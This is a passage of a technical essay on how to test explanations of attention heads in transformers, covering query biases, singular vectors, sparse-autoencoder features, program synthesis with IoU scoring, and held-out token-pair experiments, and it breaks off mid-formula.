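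Like any query bias, this one adds b_Q·k to each score before the division by √d. Training can't change the bias, but it can change the key matrix so that some tokens' keys point along the bias and others point away from it.

Silverstein and colleagues measured alignment as the cosine of the angle between a key and the bias, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions. If the keys of 50,304 tokens pointed in random directions, the best-aligned key in a head should have a cosine of about 0.58. In one set of models with the bias, the top alignment averaged 0.73, and 97% of heads exceeded the random level. In one first-layer head, the best-aligned tokens included "Considering", "Given" and "Nonetheless", and the worst-aligned were fragments such as "oll" and "rim".

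To describe such patterns across a whole model, they took the 15 best-aligned and the 15 worst-aligned tokens from each of its 144 heads and sorted them into categories. The enrichment of a category is:

enrichment = log₂(share of the best-aligned tokens / share of the worst-aligned tokens)

An enrichment of 3 means the category is eight times as common among the best-aligned tokens. Words that start sentences had positive enrichment in all 12 models of the main analysis, and question words did in 11. Garbled tokens from faulty text encoding had negative enrichment in 11.

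This is key salience, since the added term doesn't depend on the query. If numbers aligned with such a bias, all tokens, including operators, would attend to them more. The rest of the score could still contain a rule about operators.

The enrichment measure also can't show that a model favours a whole category. Suppose a vocabulary has 500 number tokens, of which ten are among a head's 15 best-aligned tokens, one is among the 15 worst, and the rest are scattered like any other tokens. Enrichment would be 3.3, slightly higher than one model's 3.19 for sentence starters, yet the head would have no particular preference for about 98% of the numbers. An average over every member of the category, with a measure of variation, would be more informative. The dot product would also be better than the cosine, because a well-aligned key with small entries gets little extra attention.

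Silverstein and colleagues also compared each model's score on a set of logic puzzles with the score of a similar model without the bias. Across 11 models, the gain from the bias tended to be larger where punctuation was more enriched (r = 0.72), but the 95% confidence interval is very wide, from 0.21 to 0.92. The scores are also coarse, since there were only 14 puzzle tasks and the changes ranged from two fewer solved to three more. The models that the bias neither helped nor harmed had an average punctuation enrichment of −0.99, slightly lower than the −0.91 of the models it harmed. The strength of alignment correlated with the gain at only 0.23. I would treat this as a hint that it matters which tokens a model makes salient, not as evidence that salient punctuation improves reasoning.

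Ordinary query biases, which the model learns, may not favour the same tokens as the fixed biases. An appendix compares the two by prediction error and puzzle scores. With the common training method AdamW, for example, learned biases reduced the error from 3.74 to 3.00. The comparison doesn't cover which tokens the learned biases favour. A learned bias can also rotate along with the keys during training, so finding out what it favours in a given model requires computing b_Q·k for that model's own tokens.

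### Singular vectors of a head

Most heads in a large model have no fixed table of scores for tokens, because scores in later layers depend on the surrounding text. Researchers therefore usually replace tokens with features, properties that the model represents as directions in its vectors. If many number tokens share a component in one direction, and a head gives high scores to keys with that component, the head's preference is much closer to a rule than to a list of token pairs.

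Singular value decomposition, a standard technique for breaking a matrix into rank-one pieces, is one way to look for such directions. It applies to the combined matrix W_QᵀW_K, which turns the vectors of two tokens directly into a score. If r is the query token's vector and s is the key token's vector, the score before division by √d is:

r·(W_QᵀW_K s) = σ₁(r·u₁)(v₁·s) + σ₂(r·u₂)(v₂·s) + …

Each term multiplies the query token's component along direction u by the key token's component along direction v, then scales the product by the singular value σ. A head that followed only the operator-number rule might need just one term with a large σ, where u marks operators and v marks numbers.

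There is no obvious reason why these mathematically convenient directions should match the features a model uses. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, investigated this in a small model whose features they could observe. They trained a head to attend whenever one feature was present in the query token and another in the key token. After training, the head had a single large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors pointed along the two features. In a larger version with 20 such pairs, all the paired features aligned with singular vectors.

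They also proved that a head trained on one pair of features ends up with a rank-one matrix. Its singular vectors match the two features exactly if the model's features are spread evenly in all directions. If the spread is uneven, the singular vectors tilt to compensate. Simulations with features as unevenly spread as GPT-2's still gave fairly good alignment, with an average cosine above 0.75.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model in advance, so Franco and colleagues say it can't be conclusively established that a singular vector aligns with a particular feature. They tested an indirect prediction instead. If singular vectors match features, and only a few features matter for any one pair of tokens, then a few terms of the sum should account for most of the attention. To allow for the softmax, they subtracted the average score of the other keys from the score of the attended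 key, then split the result into terms.

They tested this on sentences such as "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom gave the bill to", where the model should continue with the name that appears only once. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, one to four of the 64 terms were typically enough to account for the attention of the heads known to be involved in this task. This sparsity developed during training and disappeared when they rotated the singular vectors at random while keeping the singular values. The terms that contributed most were often among those with the smallest singular values, so a researcher who inspects only the terms with the largest singular values could miss them.

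Suppose that "4", "7" and "12" score highly along some direction v, and a researcher labels it "numbers". The label has the same weakness as Silverstein and colleagues' lists of 15 tokens, because it is based on extreme cases. It may also leave out something else the direction represents. Franco and colleagues found some evidence that the least important features share singular vectors when a head has more relevant features than dimensions. A "numbers" direction could therefore also respond to dates or units of measurement. A term is also positive when both of its factors are negative, so the same pair of directions that raises the score of operators with numbers can raise the score of some unrelated words with each other.

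### Comparing matching and non-matching pairs

Lee and colleagues start from a category and ask where a head represents it. They used lists of items from several categories, followed by a request for one category, and selected the heads that attended most to the requested items. For each category, they then computed a contrastive covariance:

ΔC = average of q kᵀ over matching pairs − average of q kᵀ over non-matching pairs

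Here q kᵀ is the table of products of each query entry with each key entry. If the request is for fruits, the matching keys are those of the fruits in the list, and the non-matching keys are those of everything else. Anything both groups share should cancel in ΔC. A singular value decomposition of ΔC then gives the directions in the queries and keys that account for the difference.

In artificial tasks with known features, the method recovered the right number of dimensions as long as the head had room to represent the features separately. In Llama 3.1-8B, the results for fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each had rank one. When Lee and colleagues plotted the queries and keys along these five directions, the items clustered clearly by category, and the queries for each category lined up with its keys. Swapping two items' key components along these directions moved much of the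 attention from one item to the other, far more than swapping components along five random directions did. Some of the attention didn't move, so the heads must also use something outside the five directions.

The rank of one is weaker evidence for a category rule than the clusters, which show individual items. In the calculation for fruits, every query is a request for fruits. If the queries vary independently of the particular items in the list, the average of q kᵀ is the average query times the average key. The difference between matching and non-matching pairs then has rank one regardless of how much the individual fruits vary. A head that responded strongly to apples and pears but hardly to figs would give the same rank.

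The label also depends on the comparison group. A direction that separates fruits from animals, vehicles, drinks and countries might represent fruits, or it might represent plants or solid food in general. Including carrots and bread among the non-matching items would help distinguish these. In the running example, comparing digits with ordinary words could find a direction for any token without letters, so the comparison group should also contain symbols such as "§". A separate check would then show whether "seven" has the component. Lee and colleagues point out that their method relies on a human definition of the feature, which may not correspond to the units the model uses.

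Lee and colleagues did test one kind of generalization. In a second task, the prompts list objects and the boxes that contain them, then ask which box holds a certain object. Some heads track the order in which the pairs appear. They found the directions for order using questions about one object, then tested them with questions about other objects. Changing the components for order still shifted attention, so the directions are not specific to the original object. But the language model had presumably seen all of these objects many times in training, so this doesn't show how a head would treat an unfamiliar combination.

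The same work shows how to track what a proposed feature fails to explain. Each score is a sum, so one can split it into a part due to order, a part due to the object's identity, and a remainder. In the example Lee and colleagues plot, some of the score remains unexplained. If the directions for two features overlap, the result depends on which feature one removes first.

### Writing a score as a sum of feature pairs

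A more general approach doesn't require a researcher to choose the category beforehand. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. If the query token contains feature i with strength a_i and the key token contains feature j with strength b_j, the score becomes:

score = sum over all i and j of a_i b_j s_ij + bias terms + error

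The number s_ij comes from the head's weights and is the same in every text. Together, these numbers form a score table with features in place of tokens. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes out the bias terms separately. One of them multiplies the query-side bias by the key's features, so it gives a key the same advantage for every query.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. For a given prompt, they multiplied out all the terms for a query and a key and sorted them by size. One prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". In the heads responsible, a feature for "Mary" in the query interacts with a feature for "token after 'Mary'" in the key. Separately, features for the name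 of an aunt or uncle interact with each other. The query-side bias and general name features also contribute, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names whatever the query is.

So at least three preferences, including key salience, contribute to one attention score. The heads that Kamath and colleagues found in a multiple-choice question show a similar mixture. The query-side bias makes them tend to attend to correct answers all the time, and they do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer.

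These breakdowns explain a score on one prompt, so it is easy to overstate how general they are. Kamath and colleagues warn that their labels for heads describe what the heads do on the prompt being studied, and that they don't expect the heads to do only that elsewhere. They found that the heads that help check whether a banana is yellow also help check whether 18 + 5 = 23, so "colour-checking heads" would be too narrow a label. In the arithmetic case, a feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5 interacts with a feature for the number 5.

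A large term explains a high score, but attention depends on how that score compares with the other keys' scores. There is not yet an automatic way to find the important reasons a head ignored the other tokens. Kamath and colleagues also left the effect of position for future work, and in one of their examples the error terms hid part of the mechanism.

Even a correct feature may cover less than its name suggests. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) splits the weights of a small language model into simple parts. One part of the query weights is active on only some copula verbs, which are verbs such as "is" that link a subject to a description. Someone who saw a few examples could label it "copula verbs", or even "verbs", and would then expect it to respond to words that don't activate it. A feature labelled "operator" could similarly respond to "+" and "−"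 but not to "÷".

A description can also make a general rule look like a list of specific cases. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) converts pairs of query and key features into explicit rules about tokens, such as a rule that "Vancouver" followed later by "speaks" promotes "English". In the first layer, each input feature corresponds to a single token, so the method produces a list of token pairs even for a head that treats all tokens in a category alike. To find the category, one would have to look for groups of tokens with similar rules.

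A single head may not contain the complete rule. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the parts they extracted from attention layers typically span several heads. In *Progress on Attention*, early work at Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a simplified copy of an attention layer and found that it performed considerably worse when each feature could use only one head. They also had difficulty reproducing real attention patterns from a reasonably small number of rank-one pairs of query and key features. If one head favours small numbers and another favours large ones, each head's score table will look like an exception to the rule that operators attend to numbers, even though the two heads together follow it.

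## Writing the rule as a program and scoring it on new text

Writing the rule as a program requires specifying details that a label like "operators attend to numbers" leaves out, such as how a head divides its attention between "3" and "7", or where a comma attends. The program needs these details because it must output an attention weight for every pair of query and key in the text it is given. One can then run it on text that wasn't used to write it, and compare its weights with the head's.

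For the running example, the program could be:

```
for each query token in the text:
    numbers = earlier tokens that contain only digits
    if the query is "+", "−", "×" or "÷", and there are any numbers:
        divide the attention equally among the numbers
    otherwise:
        give all the attention to the first token
```

The last line isn't part of the label. A comma's attention has to go somewhere, and the first token is a reasonable guess because Ran-Milo and colleagues found that GPT-2-style models attend to it heavily.

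### One score worked by hand

A common measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU). For every query-key pair, one takes the smaller of the two weights and the larger of the two. The IoU is the sum of the smaller ones divided by the sum of the larger ones, so it is 1 for identical attention maps and 0 for maps that don't overlap. For the "+" in "x 3 7 +", the made-up head and the program compare as follows:

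| Key token | Head | Program | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 6% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| 3 | 46% | 50% | 46% | 50% |
| 7 | 46% | 50% | 46% | 50% |
| + | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 92% | 108% |

The IoU is 92/108, or 0.85. But a program for the position rule, "attend to the two tokens before the query", also scores 0.85 because it outputs the same weights for this text.

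The two programs differ on "x 3 7 y z +". If "y" and "z" have the same key as "x", the head gives "3" and "7" about 41% of its attention each. The number program then scores 0.69 and the position program 0.06. The number program scores lower than before only because the extra letters dilute the attention. A score of 0.69 therefore means little by itself, and it is better to compare rival programs on the same text.

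Because each row of weights sums to 1, if a share m of the head's attention matches the program's, the IoU is m/(2 − m). An IoU of 0.69 therefore means that about 82% of the attention matches.

### Programs written by a language model

Writing such programs by hand for hundreds of heads would take a long time, so Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write them. They ran four models on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and recorded each head's attention. For each head, they gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of the strongest attention weights and asked for a Python function that would reproduce the head's attention on new sentences. The function could call standard language-processing libraries, for example to find the subject of a verb. They sent the best candidate back to Claude once for revision, with examples of its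 best and worst predictions. The 1,664 programs, one for each head in the four models, cost about $150 in total.

Hayes and colleagues then scored the programs on stories that had not been used to write them. With the best program in the library for each head, the mean IoU was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. An appendix table gives lower means, 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. The programs did much better than random or uniform attention in every model, but they fitted BERT comparatively poorly. BERT's tokens can attend in both directions, so there are more positions a program could pick.

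They also tested the programs inside running models by overwriting heads' attention weights with the programs' output, starting with the heads that had the highest IoU. Replacing as many as 25% of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 16%. On six question-answering benchmarks, replacing up to 30–40% did not significantly reduce performance. Heads with a higher IoU were also safer to replace, with a rank correlation stronger than 0.9 in every model.

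As a control, Hayes and colleagues gave each replaced head a random program from a different category. With 25% of TinyLlama's heads replaced this way, its accuracy on the science questions of the SciQ benchmark was 25.5%, about the score expected from guessing among four answers. So the choice of program matters to the model's accuracy. The categories failed a check for clear distinctness, so some of the "wrong" programs may have resembled the right ones. That would make the control less disruptive than intended, but the loss of accuracy was still severe.

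### Heads that mostly attend to the first token

Many of the programs that fit GPT-2 well attend mainly to the first token, which is a very common attention pattern. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that 80% of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B give the first token at least 30% of their attention on average. They argue that this helps by stopping deep models from mixing information between tokens too much.

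A program that always attends to the first token will score well on heads that usually do the same, but it will miss what is distinctive about them. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the model Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to the first token otherwise. If apostrophes precede one token in fifty, the program matches about 98% of this head's attention and has an IoU of 0.96. It would score just as well on an operator head that otherwise attends to the first token, since operators are rare in most text.

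Scoring the rows for operators separately is the obvious remedy, but the other rows still matter for detecting key salience. Reporting the trivial program's score next to the proposed program's also helps.

First-token heads also complicate the replacement experiment. In the apostrophe head, the first token has the smallest value vector, so attending to it adds very little to the residual stream. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing heads that attend strongly to the first token consistently had minimal impact. If removing a head barely affects the model, successfully replacing it with a program is weak evidence that the program describes the head correctly.

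The random programs don't settle this. If a program makes an idle head attend to ordinary words, the head will start copying information that it normally doesn't copy, which could harm the model even if deleting the head would not.

### Winning programs written for other heads

For 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, the best program was one that Claude had written for another head. Programs scored on the heads they were written for had a mean IoU of only 46% in GPT-2 and 28% in TinyLlama.

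Hayes and colleagues take this as a sign that some programs are general enough to describe many heads, which seems right. But it also means that Claude often failed to describe the head it was looking at. With 704 programs to choose from, as for TinyLlama, a few may fit a head partly by luck, so the best program's final score should come from texts that weren't used to select it.

The highest-scoring program may also be a poor explanation of the head. It might contain an elaborate rule about verbs and a fallback to the first token, and score highest only because of the fallback. One can test this by deleting the verb rule and scoring the program again. If the score hardly changes, the verb rule explains little about this head.

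### Precision and recall

A single score also doesn't show whether a rule is too broad or too narrow. Precision and recall can show this if attention is treated as yes-or-no, for example by counting any weight above 20% as attending. Precision is the share of the rule's predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of the cases where the head attends that the rule predicted.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the difference with a hypothetical neuron that responds to pets. Given pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, the neuron is active for the first three.

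| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The IoU penalizes both "animal", which is too broad but can still have high recall, and "dog", which is too narrow but can still have high precision. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by randomly deleting correct labels or adding wrong ones. Only five reliably detected the change, including IoU and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

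Researchers often look only at the texts where a head or feature responds most strongly. These texts can show a rule's recall, but they hide its failures of precision. Suppose a head attends from operators to single digits but not to longer numbers. The hundred texts where an operator attends most strongly to something will all show attention to a single digit, so they will all fit the rule "operators attend to numbers". Texts where "+" doesn't attend to "4096" would refute the rule, but this sample leaves them out because the head doesn't attend strongly in them.

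*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) had a language model write new passages to fit the descriptions of features. Eight features had descriptions that scored above 0.9 on a standard automated test, yet none of the new passages activated them. The layout of the passages may explain this for three of the eight.

Strong examples can also hide part of what a feature responds to. *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that if a feature has several kinds of trigger, its description depends largely on which kind appears among the top examples. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), descriptions based on ordinary text covered 71% of the unseen passages that activated a feature. Descriptions based on less varied passages, which were generated to activate the feature, covered only 38%.

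People can also see a pattern in a set of examples when the model doesn't use that pattern. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people the sentences that scored highest along various directions in BERT's vectors. People found a pattern in 80% of the sets for the model's own coordinates, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. So the patterns were mostly real similarities between the sentences, but finding one was no evidence that the model used that direction for anything.

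### Absences and counts

Some exceptions come from other tokens in the text. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* looked for three kinds of rule in features of each head's output in GPT-2. A skip-gram rule activates a feature when one token follows another at any distance, as when "then" comes after "If". An absence rule blocks the feature when a certain other token is present. A counting rule makes the feature's activation depend on how often a token occurs. For example, one first-layer feature responded more strongly the more often the word "games" had appeared.

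One feature shows how an absence rule works. It is active at the end of web addresses, where "com" attends to an earlier "://". But "com" has a higher attention score with "twitter" (0.097) than with "://" (0.079). If the address contains "twitter", that token draws attention away from "://" and the feature switches off. The pair "com" and "://" is unchanged, so a rule about that pair can be correct and still predict the wrong attention.

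More than a quarter of the features had such distractors even in the first layer, and they were more common in later layers. Between 5% and 25% of the examples that matched a skip-gram rule also contained a distractor. To confirm the effect, the researchers added one to four copies of the distracting word to the start of a text, and the feature became weaker with each copy. An operator head could easily have similar exceptions. If "+" had a higher score with "$" than with digits, the head would attend to numbers in homework but not in price lists.

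Around 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe a majority of features well. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules predicted them less accurately. These results probably overstate how well the rules work, because the test compared the examples that activated a feature most strongly with random inactive ones. Random text is unlikely to contain "://" followed by "com", for example, so it rarely reveals false predictions by a rule based on that pattern. The paper acknowledges that its test favours recall over precision for this reason.

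### Coverage on ordinary text

A test of how much of a head's behavior a rule explains has to include ordinary texts where the head does little. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to do this thoroughly, for one head in GPT-2 Small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers the probability of repeating it, which makes "war" more likely.

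McDougall and colleagues measured coverage by deleting everything the head does that their description leaves out. At each point in a text, they kept what the head copied from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was most inclined to repeat, and only insofar as it made those tokens less likely. They replaced the rest with its average value. Then they measured how far the model's predictions had moved (D_rule), and how far they moved when the head's entire direct contribution was replaced with its average (D_all):

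coverage = 1 − D_rule / D_all

McDougall and colleagues measured coverage of 76.9% on a large collection of web text. Coverage rose to 95.2% when they restricted only which tokens the head could draw on, so most of the shortfall came from the description of what the head writes. The restricted head still used its own attention weights for the remaining tokens, so this test shows that the description picks out the right tokens, but not that it predicts how much attention each one gets. Testing a program that has to output every weight is therefore stricter. McDougall and colleagues say they can't explain exactly when or how strongly the head acts.

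They also sorted the texts by how much the head mattered. In the 1% where it mattered most, coverage was 88.1%, so someone who studied only those texts would have overestimated the rule's coverage by about 11 percentage points.

### Heads with misleading first descriptions

More recent work shows that a description from one task often fails on a wider range of text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for browsing a head's attention across many texts, trying out new sentences, and breaking scores down into features. The paper applies it to heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including some that earlier research had described.

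One of these heads helps the model keep track of line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also attends between the pieces of long words that the tokenizer has split, such as "interpret" and "ability", and between the two pieces of a year, from "776" to "1" in 1776. A description based only on line breaks would have high precision but poor recall.

When Luger and colleagues tried every year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Its earlier behaviour with years and the features behind individual examples had both suggested a simple rule for 1000 to 1999. If each year counts equally, that rule is still 98.7% precise. Its precision on real text is probably lower, since people write about the 1990s far more often than about the 1190s.

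Another head had seemed to pick out the correct answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts where it was most active contained such a question. It seems to find whatever content the model has marked as relevant to what comes next, for example in a dialogue or when classifying sentiment. Luger and colleagues think it does one general thing, but they don't have a description precise enough to test on every example, so writing a program would also be difficult.

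They did find a precise rule for a third head, which attends to the odd one out. They wrote 185 sentences of the form "[five cities] are all cities in [country]", with one foreign city in each list. In 98% of them, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any other city in the list. On ordinary text, the rule was much harder to recognise. Some examples had nothing to do with places, and others had no odd one out.

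In one example, "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" attended strongly to the word "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08. So the head behaved roughly as the rule predicts, but a program that looks up each word in a list of places would count this as a failure. In later layers, an operator head might attend to a word like "total" because an earlier head has copied a number there.

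### Program length as evidence

A high score on new text still doesn't show whether the head has learned a category rule or a table of token pairs. A long enough table, with lines such as "if the query is '+' and the key is '3', attend", would score just as well.

The length of the program helps show whether a rule is general. Linking four operators to ten digits separately takes 40 lines, but a category rule only has to list 14 tokens. With a thousand numbers, the difference grows to 4,000 links against 1,004 tokens. If a short program predicts the head as well as a long one, the pairs must have a good deal in common. Exceptions make the program longer, so a rule that needs hundreds of them has lost most of its advantage over a table of pairs. The count of about a hundred skip-gram rules per feature in GPT-2 is a poor guide to how general the rules are, because the method used to extract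 them lists the members of a category one by one.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, found that short programs tend to go with general rules. They trained small transformers on tasks such as sorting a list or finding the most frequent letter, using inputs of up to 50 tokens, and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They then translated each model into a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, and deleted as much of the program as they could while it still matched the model on at least 90% of inputs. For one model that finds the most frequent letter, this shortened the program from 16,201,616 lines to three.

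On eight algorithmic tasks, the models handled longer inputs, and the method reduced all of them to short programs. It could not reduce any of the models for three other tasks, which failed on longer inputs. In a set of artificial languages, the models for 14 languages handled longer inputs, but the method found programs for only nine of them. So finding a short program is good evidence for a general rule, while failing to find one is weaker evidence against it.

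Counting lines can be misleading, though, because a single line in this language can contain a matrix with a separate number for every pair of tokens, which is a complete score table. Where they can, Huang and colleagues replace such matrices with simple operations such as "the key equals the query", but some matrices remain. Similarly, a program that uses a language-processing library to check whether a token is a number is short only because the library already defines what counts as one. A fair measure of length would include the matrices, word lists and exceptions.

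### Rival programs that agree on ordinary text

Even when a short program scores very well, a different program may score equally well. If two programs disagree about one operator in a thousand, their average scores on operators can differ by at most a fraction of a percentage point. New text from the same source also tends to contain the same combinations of tokens as the old text. The stories that Hayes and colleagues used probably contain very few operators, so they could hardly test a rule about "÷" and "4096".

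Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) show in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* that models can do equally well on new text that resembles their training data and still follow different rules. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as correct or incorrect. In the training data, a model could succeed either by checking that each bracket closes properly or just by checking for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on new strings of the same sort. The researchers then tested them on strings like ")(", which have equal numbers of each bracket but in the wrong order. Some models rejected nearly all of these and others accepted nearly all of them. A few relied on the first bracket, although they didn't do this on strings like those in the training data.

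Models with heads that tracked misplaced brackets on ordinary strings were more likely to reject the new strings. But the heads didn't always show the same attention pattern on the new strings. On ordinary strings, the most common type attended to places where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones if this was also true at the end of the string. Otherwise, it attended to the other places. The new strings all end with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a program written from the ordinary strings would predict attention to the other places, but a quarter of these heads did the opposite.

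## Testing on combinations the model has not seen

Li and colleagues trained bracket models that disagreed with one another only on kinds of strings left out of training. An attention head likewise needs to be tested on a combination left out of training, such as "−" and "8".

### Leaving a pair out of training

The test is straightforward for anyone who can train the model. They choose a few query-key pairs and generate training text in which the two tokens of each pair never occur together, although each often appears with other tokens. After training, they put the pairs into test texts and compare the head's attention on them with its attention on pairs from the training text. Repeating the test with other pairs and random seeds helps because the head can attend correctly to a single pair by chance.

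It matters that "−" and "8" each appear in training in other combinations, because the head computes its query from the vector for "−" and its key from the vector for "8". Training shapes the first vector through texts that combine "−" with other numbers, and the second through texts that combine "8" with other operators, so only the combination of the two is new.

A token that never appeared in training makes a much poorer test, because the result depends on the random starting direction of its embedding. In Mahajne and Moldwin's model, training would change such an embedding only through weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at every step. Over the whole run, this would shorten the embedding by about 18%.

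### Adding a second operator to the latest-even-number task

The latest-even-number task needs a second operator before it can have a useful held-out pair. If "+" were the only operator and 8 never followed it in training, the model could not learn that 8 belongs with the even numbers and would have no reason to treat it differently from 7. Suppose we add "−", which must also be followed by the latest even number. We can then leave out training examples where 8 follows "−", and the model can still learn from sequences with "+" that 8 is one of the tokens to retrieve.

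In a clean design, no training sequence has an 8 among the seven tokens before a "−", because the model's context is eight tokens long. Leaving out only the sequences where 8 is the correct answer after "−" would keep sequences like "8 3 6 −", where the answer is 6 and training discourages "−" from attending to 8. A failure on the test might then simply reflect that training. The program that generates the sequences can write "+" instead of "−" wherever one of the previous seven tokens is an 8, and write "−" more often elsewhere to keep the two operators about equally common.

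A test text could then be "1 8 3 5 −". Useful comparisons are "1 6 3 5 −", which has a familiar number in the same place, and "1 8 3 5 +", which has a familiar operator. The test should measure attention rather than the model's answer, because the model has also never had to output 8 after "−", so the head could attend to the right token while the rest of the network produced the wrong answer.

It also helps to keep an odd number such as 7 from appearing with "−" in training. In "4 1 7 3 −", a head that follows the rule should then skip the 7 and attend to the 4. This guards against mistaking a head that gives all unfamiliar pairs a high score for one that follows the rule.

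| Explanation | "−" and 8 (held out) | "−" and 7 (held out) | 5 as the query, 8 as the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category rule | Attends as strongly as to 6 | Ignores 7 | No preference for 8 |
| Pair table | Varies between training runs | Varies between training runs | Depends on the links of 5 |
| Key salience | Attends as strongly as to 6 | Ignores 7 | Prefers 8 |
| Position rule | Depends only on place | Depends only on place | Depends only on place |
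| Resemblance | Attends if the key of 8 is close to those of other even numbers | Ignores 7 if its key is close to those of other odd numbers | No preference for 8 |

A position rule alone couldn't solve the task, because the latest even number can be anywhere. Key salience, a fixed preference for even numbers regardless of the query, is however a serious alternative explanation. Any token may follow a number, so training doesn't penalise numbers for attending to even numbers too. If a third operator, "#", required the latest odd number, the preference would have to depend on the query, because the model has only one head and a fixed preference for even numbers couldn't serve both "#" and "+".

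The model's small size causes a different problem. Its queries and keys have two entries each, so the scores for one query rise steadily in one direction across the plane of keys. If the key of 8 lies between the keys of other even numbers, any query that scores those numbers above the odd ones will also score 8 above them. The head then cannot make an exception of 8, so its success would partly reflect its small size. With 64 entries, the head would have room for a separate link to each number, so success would be more informative.

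### Rules that extend to new symbols

Transformers can learn some rules that apply to symbols they have never seen. In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) studied tasks built from templates. In the simplest task, the template αα has the label +1 and αβ has the label −1. A model might train on AA, BB and AB, then have to label CC and CD.

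This task only requires comparing the two symbols, which is possible even if their embeddings are random, because a random vector usually has a much larger dot product with itself than with another random vector. Boix-Adserà and colleagues made the comparison easier by adding one trainable number to each head, which raises the score between identical tokens. This reduced the training data needed by about a factor of ten.

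Being a number, by contrast, is a property of a single token, and a new token's random embedding contains no information about it. The surrounding text could supply that information, for instance by defining the token, but a head in the first layer has no access to that context. Success on the same-or-different task therefore gives no reason to expect "+" to attend to a new numeral.

For templates with numerical labels, Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that a wide enough one-layer transformer can learn any such task. Except with a small probability of roughly δ, its error on new symbols is at most:

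C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

n is the number of training examples, C is a constant that depends on the task, and ρ measures the variety of the symbols. If no symbol fills a blank in more than 1% of the examples of each template, ρ is at least 100. The second term doesn't shrink as n grows, so the guarantee requires more varied symbols as well as more examples. Ordinary fully connected networks, which have no attention, fail on new symbols however much data they are trained on.

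The proof assumes that only the last layer is trained and that the attention weights stay at their random starting values. It shows that a transformer's structure makes the relation between symbols available to later parts of the network, but not that training produces query and key weights that follow a rule.

Variety depends on how training examples share symbols by accident, as well as on the number of symbols. Guan and Bradic (2026) analysed this accidental sharing in *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*. With ten symbols used equally often, two examples of the template αα share a symbol 10% of the time, while two examples of αβ do so 38% of the time. The single number ρ does not capture this difference. Guan and Bradic show that two sets of examples can use every token equally often and still differ in how well a model generalizes, because the accidental overlaps connect different examples.

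Their theory also trains only the last layer, so we can't use it to choose exactly which operator-number pairs to hold out. But it is a good reason to scatter the held-out pairs across operators and numbers, and to report which pairs remained in training as well as how many. If "−" never appeared in training with any number above 5, for example, the test couldn't separate the effect of a new pairing from the effect of a new range.

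### Why unused tokens fail

Outputting a new symbol is harder than classifying a string that contains one. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that transformers with large embeddings fail even to repeat a single unseen symbol. *To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in 10-layer models trained on logic puzzles. A puzzle might state "If A then B" and "A", and ask whether B is true. The models had to write out each reasoning step. Lazić and colleagues kept 100 tokens out of training and later used them as names in the puzzles.

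Standard models solved puzzles with familiar names but failed when even one name was new. They ignored the new name or wrote a familiar one in its place. Adding an attention component that copies input tokens helped with one new name if training had used enough different names, but it didn't help when all the names were new.

Part of the reason is that the vectors for unused tokens become nearly identical during training. For two tokens that never appear in the training data, Lazić and colleagues proved that each step of gradient descent changes the distance between their output vectors as follows:

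new distance ≤ (1 − λη + ηr²p) × old distance

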